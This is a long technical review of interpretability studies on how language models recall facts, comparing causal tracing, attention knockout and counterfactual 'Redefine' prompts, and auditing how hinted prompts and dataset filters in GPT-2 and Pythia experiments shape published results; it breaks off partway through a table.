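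Unlike left-to-right models, masked diffusion language models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the state at "Ong" can depend on "is a citizen of". According to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), causal tracing in these models still finds an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLP blocks, but the peak is weaker and recall is more distributed. The restriction to earlier words therefore cannot be the only reason for a peak at the end of the name, although it may make the peak sharper.

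### What noise on the subject leaves out

Causal tracing usually adds noise only to the subject, so every position before the subject has the same state in the clean and corrupted runs. For "The official language of Australia is", restoring the clean state at "language" replaces a vector with an identical copy, so the tracing effect there is exactly zero in every layer, regardless of the model. A heat map that is dark at "Australia" and blank at "official language" is therefore no evidence that the model ignores the relation.

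Positions after the subject behave differently, but restoring them also gives an incomplete account of the relation. In "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", the word "citizen" enters the first layer without noise. Its state changes only through information from the noised name, which reaches it directly or through the words in between. Restoring that state brings back the information from "Thomas Ong" and whatever the model had computed from it. It can't show what the meaning of "citizen" itself contributes, because the noise never removed that meaning.

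The tracing effect has the same limit by definition, because both of its terms include the intact relation. Suppose, using invented figures, that "English" has a probability of 0.60 after the clean Australian prompt and 0.20 after the noised one, because many countries have English as an official language. The map can then attribute a gain of at most 0.40. It leaves out the 0.20 that the relation supplies without the subject, because that is part of the baseline.

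*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports such contributions from "relation heads", attention heads that raise the logits of many plausible answers to a relation and hardly depend on the subject. The paper classifies a head as a relation head if, on average, the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's tokens to the head's effect on the answer's logit. A head that does not depend on the subject at all writes the same vector in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring its output has no effect. Subject-based tracing would therefore miss it even if it supplied much of the final logit. One trace in Meng and colleagues may be a similar case, since no group of MLP outputs within the subject's name was decisive and the model seemed to guess "piano" mainly from the word "performing" in the prompt.

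Adding noise to the relation instead of the subject reveals effects at the relation's tokens. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) did this in GPT-2 XL with 1,207 of the known facts and found significant effects in early layers at the relation's tokens and in middle attention layers at the last corrupted token. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) used the same model and found the effects concentrated at the relation's last token, from early to middle-late layers.

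These maps have their own limitation, which is that they cannot measure the subject's role. With noise only on "is a citizen of", the states at "Thomas Ong" stay clean throughout, so their tracing effects are zero by construction. In that prompt, the last token of the relation is also the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts, so high scores there partly reflect its position. Comparing scores between a subject map and a relation map would not show whether the subject or the relation matters more, because each map measures recovery from a different kind of damage.

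The choice of which tokens to corrupt could also create a peak at the edge of the corrupted span. But when Meng and colleagues extended the noise by one token, the early site they had found stayed at the end of the name, though somewhat reduced.

### Enrichment first, selection later

This is all consistent with Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, in which the model first enriches the subject's representation and later uses the relation to select a property. Their account requires the states at "Ong" to be identical. If the model then gives different answers to the two prompts about him, the computation that separates the answers must take place after his name. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis is also consistent with this, since it holds that MLP blocks return multiple properties of a subject.

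Left-to-right processing thus rules out only the narrow claim that a block at the end of the name in a subject-first prompt retrieves the one property the sentence is about to request. The broader claim, that such blocks retrieve many properties at once, can still be tested. Geva and colleagues tested part of it by giving later attention blocks an early-layer version of the subject's states. The blocks then produced the eventual answer up to 50% less often. Using early-layer states for the other words caused a smaller drop. Processing at the name therefore adds something that selection depends on, while the states at the relation words are usable from much earlier layers.

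A more recent experiment separates the relation from the answer at the last position. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the state at the final token of one prompt into another and recorded what the model wrote. For example, the state might come from a prompt asking for the language of Japan and be copied into one asking for the capital of France. If the model then writes "French", the copied state carried the relation but not the country. If it writes "Japanese", the state carried the finished answer.

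In the middle layers of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the relation alone transferred in 79% to 86% of cases at its peak, while the finished answer transferred in at most 11%. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation began to control the output at layer 10 and the country at layer 20. Across the models, the gap between the two was 10 to 16 layers. A stricter threshold for control reduced it to 4 layers in one model, but the relation still came first.

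Agarwal also copied the state at the country's position from one prompt to another with the same relation. This changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers. In the earliest layers that is almost unavoidable, because replacing the state of a one-token name before any processing amounts to replacing the word. The successes in later layers are more informative, because they show that the information about the country needed for the answer had not yet reached the last position.

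Agarwal's prompts include relation-first sentences such as "The capital of France is", but this test cannot show whether the model's state at the country name already reflects the relation, because both prompts in a pair use the same relation. One could instead copy the state at "Japan" from a question about its language into a question about the capital of France. If the model answered "Tokyo", that would indicate that the state carries general information about Japan, while "Japanese" would indicate that the model had already selected the language there.

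### Answers of one token

Ortu and colleagues kept only records with one-token answers to simplify their implementation. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses only CounterFact records whose true and false objects are both single tokens. It applies causal tracing to models whose MLP blocks consist of many separate "experts".

The filter selects by spelling and frequency, not by the kind of fact. Tokenizers generally reserve single tokens for strings that are common in the text used to build them, so the filter favours large cities, famous companies and widely spoken languages over small towns and little-known people. This could affect which of two competing answers a model gives, as the fame of the false capital did in Yu and colleagues' prompts. The same bias may influence results on Redefine prompts, but this is conjecture because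 the filter removes the records that could show it.

The tokenizer also affects which records remain after filtering. Saynova and colleagues found that the Llama 2 tokenizer is more prone to split correct answers into small pieces. For "Don Broco, that was started in", Llama 2 7B predicts "Bed", the beginning of "Bedford". For a Byzantine emperor's place of death, it predicts "Constantin", the beginning of "Constantinople". A one-token filter would drop both records for this model but might keep them for another. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore produce different results partly because they were tested on different facts.

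Other studies accept the first piece as a stand-in for the whole answer. Saynova and colleagues count a sufficiently long prediction as correct if it matches the start of the right answer, and Geva and colleagues treat "Wash" as the answer where the full name is "Washington". This keeps more records but changes the quantity measured. If "Bedford" consists of "Bed" and "ford", then

p("Bedford") = p("Bed") × p("ford" | "Bed")

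The first factor, the probability of "Bed", covers every continuation that begins with "Bed", including "Bedfordshire" and ordinary words, so it is at least as large as the probability of the full name and can be much larger. An intervention might also raise the probability of "Bed" while leaving "ford" unlikely to follow. When two answers share their first token, as "New York" and "New Zealand" do in many tokenizers, the difference between their first-token logits is always zero, however clearly the model prefers one answer.

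Evidence on longer answers suggests that the difference is more than a technicality. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked predictions through the layers on MQuAKE, a dataset with answers of varying length, and recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked highly:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

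The remaining tokens of a longer answer reached the top much sooner than its first token, because the model already has "Bed" in its context when it predicts "ford". The paper suggests that the first token takes longest because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. Familiarity is another possible explanation, since one-token answers tend to be common names. Comparing answers of different lengths cannot separate the two explanations unless the answers are matched for frequency. Under either explanation, the layer at which one-token answers appear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the two models that Ortu and colleagues used, is a poor guide to where longer answers appear.

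*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also treats the first token as a separate problem. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and counts how many of a model's errors this corrects. The method examines only behaviour, so it cannot show which layers are involved. Even work on longer outputs doesn't always measure whole answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, but when it analyses attention, it scores each answer by its first token.

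One-token scoring suits attention heads that copy, which Ortu and colleagues describe as attending to a token in the prompt and passing it on to the next prediction. If the false answer is "Google", one such step copies the whole answer, and Δcofa measures the full benefit. For a longer answer, the model would have to copy the first token, then find its place in the earlier sentence again and copy the next. A score taken after one step would miss the rest. A one-token test therefore cannot measure how well a model copies names in general. Experiments would be needed to show whether the same heads would also dominate with longer names, and how copy suppression would affect the later tokens.

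### Completing a Redefine prompt by repetition

A model can complete the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" with a simple rule, by matching the words to their earlier occurrence and repeating what came next. Two attention heads can implement this rule together. The first records at each position which token preceded it. The second, at the final "by", attends to the token that followed the earlier "by", which is "Google", and copies it. Interpretability researchers call the second head an induction head, and Ortu and colleagues attribute the copying in their prompts to such heads.

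The rule makes no use of what an iPhone is, who made it or whether the first sentence is true. It would complete "Florp was tindled by Google. Florp was tindled by" equally well. It follows from the prompt that a model can produce the counterfactual token without comparing the claim with a stored fact. Experiments that remove the repetition can test the further conjecture that GPT-2 small does this in most of the 96% of cases in which "Google" comes out ahead of "Apple".

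If a model only repeated the earlier sentence, the false answer should win as often for facts the model knows as for facts it doesn't. Ortu and colleagues kept only known facts, so their data can't test this. In the capital-city prompts, however, the outcome depended on how common the country's name was in the training data, which repetition alone would not predict. Ortu and colleagues also found that factual answers become more common when the two answers are similar. This too suggests that repetition is not the whole explanation, although similarity between two words doesn't measure how well a model knows a fact.

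The word "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to treat the first sentence as true from then on, which makes "Google" the cooperative answer. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the model should answer truthfully or comply, so the share of factual answers doesn't measure accuracy.

The prompts in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) state the capital of A, then the capital of B, and then begin the sentence about A again. Both earlier sentences end in "is" followed by a capital, so the model has to match the subject as well as the last few words to choose between them. A model that copied the most recent capital would be wrong. The design tests whether the model matches the subject when it copies, but it does not test recall, because the prompt contains the right answer.

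### Names that contain the answer

In a hinted prompt, the subject includes the true answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite was developed by". The model can answer "Nintendo" either because it has stored a fact about this console or because it copies the word from the console's name. Ortu and colleagues' contrast between a fact from memory and a word from the prompt doesn't hold here, because both the true and false answers are in the prompt. In the Redefine version, the true answer occurs twice before the model answers, once in each sentence, and the false answer occurs only once.

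The standard methods give the same result whether the model recalls the answer or copies it from the prompt. Noise on the subject corrupts both the cue for the stored fact and the visible word, and restoring a clean state at the subject can bring back either. A head that retrieves the developer from "Nintendo DS Lite" and a head that copies "Nintendo" both attend from the last position to the subject and raise the same logit. Blocking that attention removes both contributions. A head with a negative Δcofa may therefore be a copying head that happens to copy the true answer. Projecting a single head's output onto the vocabulary doesn't help, since both heads would promote the same "Nintendo" token.

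Some selection rules would accept these prompts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* requires that adding noise to the subject sufficiently reduce the model's preference for the true answer, and a hinted prompt can meet that requirement just because the noise removes its hint. The paper's own example is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with the answer "Virginia".

Invented names can separate the two routes, because a model has no stored facts about them. In an example from Saynova and colleagues, GPT-2 XL's top three predictions for "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" included "Hell". Llama 2 7B likewise gave "Lim" as a prediction for "Limanaga, the capital city of". At least for these prompts, copying part of the name is enough to fill the answer position. These examples don't show that a model also copies when it knows the fact.

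A name can also suggest an answer without containing it. Meng and colleagues found that the title "Madame" mattered most in a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died. A filter that compares the subject's letters with the answer's would miss this case.

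## What the datasets contain, and how results change when they are split

Most of the prompts behind the Redefine results for GPT-2 small are hinted, meaning that the subject contains the true answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite was developed by". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, searched every subject for the true answer and found it in 6,229 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and in 2,855 of the separate set of 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B.

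An average over such a set combines prompts that call for a stored fact with prompts that a model can complete by copying part of a name. Splitting the set shows how much each group contributes. The sample used for causal tracing needs a similar check because, although it contains no hinted prompts, many of its answers are easy to guess in other ways.

### Prompts that fail the stated filter

Ortu and colleagues report that they kept only facts the model completes correctly without the false sentence. But when Dotsinski and colleagues ran the prompts without that sentence, the factual token was the top prediction for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts and only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. For the other 4,821, GPT-2 small ranks another token first. If it repeats the false answer in the Redefine version of one of these prompts, that is weak evidence that the prompt overrode a fact the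 model had learned.

The size of the original pool may help explain what went wrong. Ortu and colleagues drew their prompts from 219,180 samples, which is exactly ten times 21,918, one less than the number of records in CounterFact. Each record comes with ten neighbourhood prompts, so the pool may consist of those prompts with almost nothing filtered out. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and it cannot be the full explanation. Two random draws from one pool would contain nearly the same share of hinted prompts, not 62% and 29%, so some of the selection must have depended on the model.

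To repair the data, Dotsinski and colleagues merged the two sets and filtered them again for each model. They kept a prompt only if the model's top prediction was the factual token for the plain version, and either the factual or the counterfactual token for the Redefine version. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B.

The main findings held with the corrected filter. On the new GPT-2 set, the model gave the factual token in 304 cases, or 5%. When Dotsinski and colleagues amplified the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the counterfactual token by a factor of 5, the number rose to 2,722, or 45%. The faulty filter therefore does not explain the jump from 4% to 50% that Ortu and colleagues reported. But the new filter does not remove hinted prompts.

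### How the hinted prompts raise the average

Campregher and colleagues repeated the amplification on the original GPT-2 prompts with several values of α. They counted a prompt as factual only when the model actually predicted the factual token, and put predictions of any third word in a separate group:

| α | Factual predictions among 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (normal strength) | 412 |
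| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

In these counts, GPT-2 small produces the factual token in about half of the prompts at α = 5, so the original 50% did not come only from comparing the two candidate answers. The best α here is 10 instead of 5, but the two results are close.

At α = 10, however, the model gave the factual token in 71% of the hinted prompts and only 23% of the others. Weighting each rate by the share of prompts in its group gives the overall rate:

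(0.6229 × 71%) + (0.3771 × 23%) = 44.2% + 8.7% = 52.9%

Counting directly from the table gives 52.7%, so the two subgroup rates account for the headline figure to within rounding. About 84% of all the factual answers come from hinted prompts.

The overall rate depends on the share of prompts that are hinted. If that share is h, the rate is 23% + h × 48 percentage points. GPT-2 small with the same two heads amplified would score about 37% if 28.55% of the prompts were hinted, as in the Pythia set, and 23% if none were. These estimates assume that the rate within each group stays the same, which it might not if the prompts covered other relations.

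The intervention still raises the rate of factual answers on prompts without a hint. At normal strength, GPT-2 small gave only 412 factual answers in the whole set. If all of them had come from the 3,771 unhinted prompts, the starting rate in that group would have been 10.9%, so amplification at least doubled it.

The results on the remaining unhinted prompts fit the account of L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that suppress copying. The model predicted neither the true nor the false answer in 45% of all unhinted prompts, and the false answer in about 32%. Suppressing "Google" makes other words more likely but doesn't determine which one the model predicts. In a hinted prompt, other heads can still copy the true answer from the subject, but in an unhinted prompt the model has to supply it from memory, which GPT-2 small often fails to do.

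The gap between 71% and 23% may also partly reflect facts that GPT-2 small never knew. Campregher and colleagues assumed that the prompts met the stated filter, so their unhinted group may include many such facts. The published totals are not enough to work out how many. They give 6,229 hinted prompts and 5,179 that pass the filter, so anywhere from none to all of the unhinted prompts could pass. Splitting the repaired GPT-2 set into hinted and unhinted prompts would help separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of the missing hint, but neither replication reports that split.

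In Pythia-6.9B, hinted prompts again produced more factual answers than unhinted ones after amplification, but the gap was much smaller. In the unhinted group, the factual rate rose from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues take this as a sign that Pythia relies more on recall. The unhinted group's starting rate roughly equals the 30% that Ortu and colleagues found for the whole set, so hints seem to make little difference to Pythia before the intervention.

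Campregher and colleagues suggest that the two sets differ because the models differ in ability. If a filter keeps only correct completions, a small model passes mainly on prompts where the answer is visible, while a larger one also passes on harder facts. The audit by Dotsinski and colleagues complicates this explanation because almost half of the GPT-2 prompts don't meet the filter, though a looser filter could still have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, the two sets test the models on different material. Ortu and colleagues reported that amplification brought both models to 50%, but the two figures average over very different mixtures of prompts, so they don't show that the intervention works equally well in both models.

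### Results by topic

The hinted prompts are concentrated in a few topics. Dotsinski and colleagues used an Nvidia classifier to sort the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts into 26 topics. Two of these, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", accounted for over half of the prompts. Almost all the prompts in these two topics are about which company makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". In "Arts and Entertainment", typical prompts are about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, and the celebrity's name or the film's title doesn't usually contain the answer.

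Amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 at α = 5 worked for half of the prompts overall, but its effect varied widely across these areas. Factual answers came to outnumber counterfactual ones only in "Autos and Vehicles", "Computers and Electronics" and "Internet and Telecom". In every other area, most answers were still counterfactual.

The split also changes how to interpret Ortu and colleagues' finding that the factual token scored highest at the subject in the early layers of GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues found the same pattern in "Autos and Vehicles", but in "Arts and Entertainment" neither answer had a strong logit at the subject. The simplest explanation is that "Honda" scores highly at the subject "Honda Aviator" because the subject contains that word. The prompts used with Pythia-6.9B contain far fewer hints, and in that model Dotsinski and colleagues found that the factual token scored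 lower at the subject than at the relation words.

This weakens the Redefine prompts as evidence for subject enrichment, but it does not affect Geva and colleagues' own evidence, which concerns many related words and comes from a different sample.

Topic and hint are hard to separate here because, compared with prompts about films, prompts about products have companies as answers, use different templates, and may concern facts that are easier for GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether the hint, the topic or the task produces the difference. One could compare pairs within the product areas, such as "iPhone" and "Nintendo DS Lite", where the question is the same and only the hint varies.

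To see whether the pattern holds outside CounterFact, they also tried MQuAKE, whose prompts mostly concern entertainment, sport, law and government. They extracted 8,346 prompts, but GPT-2 small completed only about 500 correctly. After they removed those for which the Redefine version produced a third word, 228 remained. Amplification had a weaker effect on these than on the original prompts. The largest relative gain was again in "Computers and Electronics", where factual answers rose from 2 to 8 out of only nine prompts. Factual answers also rose noticeably in "Arts and Entertainment", which the researchers had not expected, while counterfactual answers increased in "People and Society". The researchers call these results tentative, and 228 prompts across many topics are too few to confirm a difference between any two topics.

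The same composition problem affects the link Ortu and colleagues found between similar answers and factual predictions. They did not check whether hinted prompts are equally common at every level of similarity. The names of two carmakers or two software companies may well count as similar words. If so, the most similar pairs would include many from prompts whose product name contains the answer.

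### Heads that change roles with the kind of answer

Averages over a mixed set can also hide the role of a single attention head. Campregher and colleagues matched each prompt to its ParaRel template and had GPT-4o classify the kinds of subject and answer the template calls for. They checked the labels by hand, then measured each head's Δcofa separately for each category.

The six most influential heads in GPT-2 small varied in strength between categories, but L10H7 and L11H10 always favoured the factual token, and the four main copying heads always favoured the counterfactual one. To find out whether the subject or the answer caused this variation, the researchers compared groups of 124 prompts that differed in only one of the two. Changing the kind of answer made far more difference than changing the kind of subject.

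Pythia-6.9B showed larger differences. The three main categories of answer in its set were locations, languages and organisations, and several heads were active for some of these and nearly inactive for others:

| Head | Role by category of answer |
|---|---|
| L24H5 | Favours the counterfactual token for locations and the factual token for languages, with little effect for organisations |
| L20H18 | Favours the factual token for locations and languages, but not noticeably for organisations |
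| L21H7 | Favours the factual token mainly for organisations |
| L16H17 | Favours the counterfactual token mainly for organisations |
| L19H31 | Favours the counterfactual token mainly for locations and languages |

Head L24H5 has a mean Δcofa of only 0.03 over the whole set, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it. But its standard deviation is 0.78, which means it often has a strong effect in one direction or the other, and these effects cancel out in the mean. L18H10, with a mean of 0.00, also changes direction between categories.

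L20H18 favours the factual token most strongly of all the heads in Pythia overall, and is one of the three that Ortu and colleagues amplified. If it contributes little when the answer is a company, its high rank depends on how many prompts ask for places and languages. With the proportions of the GPT-2 prompts, where companies are the most common answer, a different head might have ranked first.

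Campregher and colleagues looked for further evidence in the heads' weights, with the technique that Yu and colleagues had used to find geographical words in their memory head. L20H18 promotes words for places and languages, and L24H5 promotes geographical words, which matches how both heads behave. But L21H7, which is active for organisations, promotes words about food, clothing and hobbies.

These results come from logit inspection. Campregher and colleagues did not amplify or disable heads separately for each category, so they did not test whether L24H5 changes the model's answers as its Δcofa suggests. The split also cannot fully separate the category of the answer from the wording of the prompt. Each relation has its own templates, so prompts that ask for a language share a few sentence frames, and a head might respond to the word "language" in the prompt as much as to the category of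 the answer. The researchers also hypothesize that larger models have more specialised heads, but their evidence comes from two models of different families, and they concede that a proper test would compare several sizes within one family.

### The known facts behind causal tracing

Meng and colleagues built their causal tracing sample only from prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, but a model can complete a prompt correctly without having stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues give the example of Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. A model that completes the sentence with "Sweden" may have stored where she was born, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden.

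They examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and looked for two kinds of shortcut. To detect name bias, they gave the model the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following country:" (or "city") and flagged the original prompt if its answer was among the ten most probable continuations. To detect prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word such as "it" or "she" and again checked whether the answer was in the top ten. The first check flagged "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" (answer "Italy"), and the second flagged "MacApp, a product created by" (answer "Apple").

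The filters flagged 510 prompts: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. Only 205 of the prompts had a person as the subject and could be checked for name bias, so 175 of 205, or 85%, were flagged. (The paper gives this share as 92.5%, which does not match its own counts.)

Saynova and colleagues then used the number of times people had viewed a subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 as a rough indicator of whether the model would have memorised facts about it. A score of 1,000 served as the threshold. Combining the two checks gives the following picture:

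| | Shortcut flagged | No shortcut flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure subject (score up to 1,000) | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Better-known subject (score above 1,000) | 338 | 478 | 816 |

The totals leave out 28 prompts without a score. Only 478 of the 1,209 prompts, or about 40%, have a well-known subject and no detected shortcut. For these prompts, recall of a stored fact is the most likely explanation.

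The model may still know some of the facts in the other 60%, because the filters detect only that it could have guessed the answer through a shortcut. A top-ten criterion is easy to meet when most of the plausible answers are a few large countries. Page views measure public interest in 2019, not how often a name occurred in GPT-2's training data. The filters also miss some guesses. CounterFact has only one main prompt for each fact, so Saynova and colleagues could not test whether the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses.

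Adding noise to the subject provides a second check on the same sample. If the model needs the subject to produce the answer, noise should lower the answer's probability. In 22 prompts, noise raised it, and the filters had already flagged 20 of these. Some of these prompts use templates that almost determine the answer. For "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", the model predicted "Islam" for every subject. In another 37 prompts, noise reduced the probability by less than 40%. These include "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice", which leaves little choice but "hockey", and "[X]'s expertise is in the field of quantum", followed by "physics". Across the sample, the relative drop in probability was smaller for prompts with prompt bias (rank correlation −0.41).

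GPT-2 XL probably generated the word "ice" in the hockey prompt, since these prompts can include text written by the model. Bau Lab's *known 1000*, the released file of these prompts, contains further examples, such as "Tizen is developed by a consortium of companies including". The added text usually makes the sentence more fluent, but it can also reveal the answer or reverse the meaning. Saynova and colleagues found the word "not" in eight of the 1,209 prompts. One reads "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and the dataset counts "French" as correct. In another, the expertise of a medical association is "not in the field of" medicine. The model's prediction matches the stored object in each case, but the completed sentence is false. These prompts are too few to change an average much.

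### Why this sample contains no hinted prompts

Saynova and colleagues also checked for lexical overlap by searching for the answer as a string within the subject, and found none among the 1,209 prompts. Campregher and colleagues found 62% with essentially the same test, and the results differ because the two groups used different samples.

CounterFact does contain hinted records. Its listing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes "Nissan Sentra, produced by" with the true answer "Nissan". GPT-2 XL should find such prompts easy, so its correct completions should include some of them. Meng and colleagues do not mention removing them when they describe how they built the sample. Chance is unlikely to explain why the sample has none. If just 1% of the eligible prompts had been hinted, the probability of drawing none in 1,209 independent draws would be about 1 in 190,000.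 The most plausible explanation is a filter that the paper does not describe, but the published record does not confirm this.

The selection of the GPT-2 small prompts evidently used no such filter and favoured products with the maker's name in them. The hinted share of 62% does not undermine the causal tracing results, because the tracing sample has no such names, so copying the answer from the subject's name cannot have produced a peak there. The clean result for the tracing sample also does not rule out copying on the Redefine prompts.

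A string search also misses words closely related to the answer. For example, Bau Lab's file includes "The capital of Roman Republic is" with the answer "Rome", which is not a substring of "Roman Republic".

### Four kinds of prediction

An audit can show that a sample is mixed, but not how the mixture affects tracing results. To measure this effect, Saynova and colleagues built the PRISM datasets, which have separate groups of prompts for four kinds of prediction. They made one dataset each for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because one model may guess a fact that another recalls.

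Three criteria define the groups. The first is whether the model's prediction completes a fact, as when a question about a birthplace gets a place rather than "the". The second is whether the model is confident, meaning that the same answer appears among its top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. The third is whether the answer comes from memory of the fact or from a shortcut.

- Generic language modelling covers sentences that don't call for a fact. The researchers cut sentences from Wikipedia short at a point where an ordinary word follows, as in "Benjamin later joined a number of", which GPT-2 XL continues with "other".
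- Guesswork covers answers of the right type that the model gives without confidence. The subjects are obscure, and the answer appears for only one of the paraphrases. GPT-2 XL places the origin of Sonar Kollektiv in Russia, for example, although the correct answer is Berlin.
- Heuristics recall covers confident answers about invented people and things, which the model cannot have memorised. Each answer has to match exactly one kind of shortcut. For "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", the model predicts "Japan".
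- Exact fact recall covers confident, correct answers about well-known subjects for which the filters detect no shortcut, such as "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with the answer "Singapore".

The facts come from LAMA and cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship, field of work and capital cities. Saynova and colleagues avoided relations with much overlap between subject and answer, so they left out the relation between products and their makers, which dominates the GPT-2 Redefine prompts. The groups also contain different numbers of facts. For GPT-2 XL, the 1,322 prompts for exact recall are rewordings of only 191 facts.

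The filters are imperfect here too. GPT-2 XL confidently answered 1,771 prompts about invented subjects even though no filter detected a shortcut. Some of these answers had an obvious cause, such as the model connecting "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. The researchers excluded these prompts from the heuristics group. For exact recall, they required both a well-known subject and no shortcut detected by the filters, so a prompt could not qualify just because the filters missed a shortcut.

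### Tracing and attention knockout in each group

Saynova and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 prompts from each group, and also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout. The results for GPT-2 XL differed clearly between the groups. The last two columns give the largest drop in the prediction's probability when the researchers blocked attention to the subject or to the remaining words:

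| Kind of prediction | Where restoration has most effect | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | MLP blocks in the middle layers, last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics recall | No single position stands out | Little or none | About 20% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers, last position | 7% | 50% |

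Only exact fact recall, the group with the best evidence of recall, clearly showed the peak that Meng and colleagues had reported in the middle MLP blocks at the end of the subject's name. The generic sentences serve as a control for whether tracing produces this peak at the end of any name. They also begin with a subject, which the researchers corrupted in the same way, but they showed no such peak. Saynova and colleagues conclude that their results support the original claim about middle MLP blocks, and they reached the same conclusions with the Llama 2 models.

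The knockout results partly support Geva and colleagues. Blocking the subject had a larger effect in exact recall than the 60% they had measured, while the relation words mattered less. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures average over recall and guesswork. The mean of 80% and 40% is 60%, which fits this explanation, but the check is rough because the proportions of recall and guesswork in the earlier sample are unknown.

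The result for heuristics is weak because it averages two opposite effects, which together look like no effect. When the answer comes from prompt bias, blocking attention to the subject raises the answer's probability, since the unfamiliar name only interferes with the default answer. The same intervention slightly lowers the probability when the answer comes from name bias.

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 prompts for exact recall with 340 for heuristics and 330 for guesswork. The average effect again peaked at the last subject token, although two thirds of the prompts show no clear peak there when traced separately. If a third of the prompts have a strong effect at one place and the rest have weak effects scattered elsewhere, the average still has a peak at that place, at least a third as high as the strong effect.

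Exact recall dominates partly because of how tracing effects are averaged. Suppose, with invented figures, that noise lowers one answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.10 and another's from 0.06 to 0.01. If a restoration recovers half of each loss, the first prompt contributes 0.25 to the average and the second only 0.025. Saynova and colleagues therefore normalised the effects, as Hase and colleagues had done, so that each of these prompts would count as 0.5. After normalisation, the mixed sample still had a peak at the last subject token, but a weaker one. The original tracing results used raw probabilities, so they gave more weight to confident predictions.

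This experiment shows that an averaged peak can appear even when the model produces most answers in the sample by some means other than recall. Saynova and colleagues note that it does not prove the original sample had the same composition. The original claim is therefore still supported for recall, but not for every correct completion. Mixing in other prompts may even have made the peak look weaker than it is when a model recalls a fact.

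The groups are also less distinct than the averages suggest. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's group from its tracing effects alone. For GPT-2 XL, it classified 729 of 1,000 prompts correctly, compared with about 250 by chance. It classified 227 of the 250 generic sentences correctly, but labelled 52 of the 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristics. A tracing map for a single prompt is therefore an unreliable test of whether the model recalled the fact.

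Confidence also affects the results within each group. The main comparison used the prompts with the most probable predictions. When the researchers used those with the least probable predictions instead, the state at the last position mattered more. They think either their measure of confidence has a weakness or models process uncertain answers differently.

The groups also differ in their subjects, which are well known in the prompts for exact recall, obscure in those for guesswork, and invented in those for heuristics. The peak might therefore reflect how much the model knows about a subject in general, not whether it is recalling the particular fact. This would fit with the finding that, in subject-first prompts, the state at the end of the name does not depend on the relation. One could test this using questions that the model gets wrong about well-known people. If the peak remained,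 it would indicate familiarity with the person, and if it disappeared, the case for recall of the specific fact would be stronger.

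## What happens when the same facts are worded differently

Ortu and colleagues chose to use the word "Redefine" and to repeat the sentence, but neither choice has anything to do with who developed the iPhone. The two replications that audited the prompts' contents also changed this wording while amplifying the same heads in the same way. These replications are not fully independent of each other, because both come from the University of Amsterdam, list Maria Heuss as an author, and build on the original code and prompts.

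New wording can change which heads score highest, how large their scores are, and which answer the model gives. These need not change together. A head can remain the strongest even if its score shrinks, and the model's answers can change a great deal while the same heads score highest. Evidence that a head keeps its role under new wording is therefore not evidence that amplifying it will have the same effect under that wording.

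### New frames for the two sentences

Campregher and colleagues were concerned that the heads might respond to a grammatical pattern, since most of the prompts have the form subject, relation, object. They wrote two alternatives to this plain frame. One begins "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and the other begins "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". They then combined every frame for the false sentence with every frame for the unfinished one, which gave nine versions of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. The table gives the number of prompts for which GPT-2 small predicted the factual token, at normal strength (α = 1) and with the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer amplified:

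| Frame of the false sentence | Frame of the unfinished sentence | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Plain | Consider | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| Plain | Many people know | 749 | 6,066 | 3,474 |
| Consider | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Consider | Many people know | 259 | 5,636 | 4,794 |
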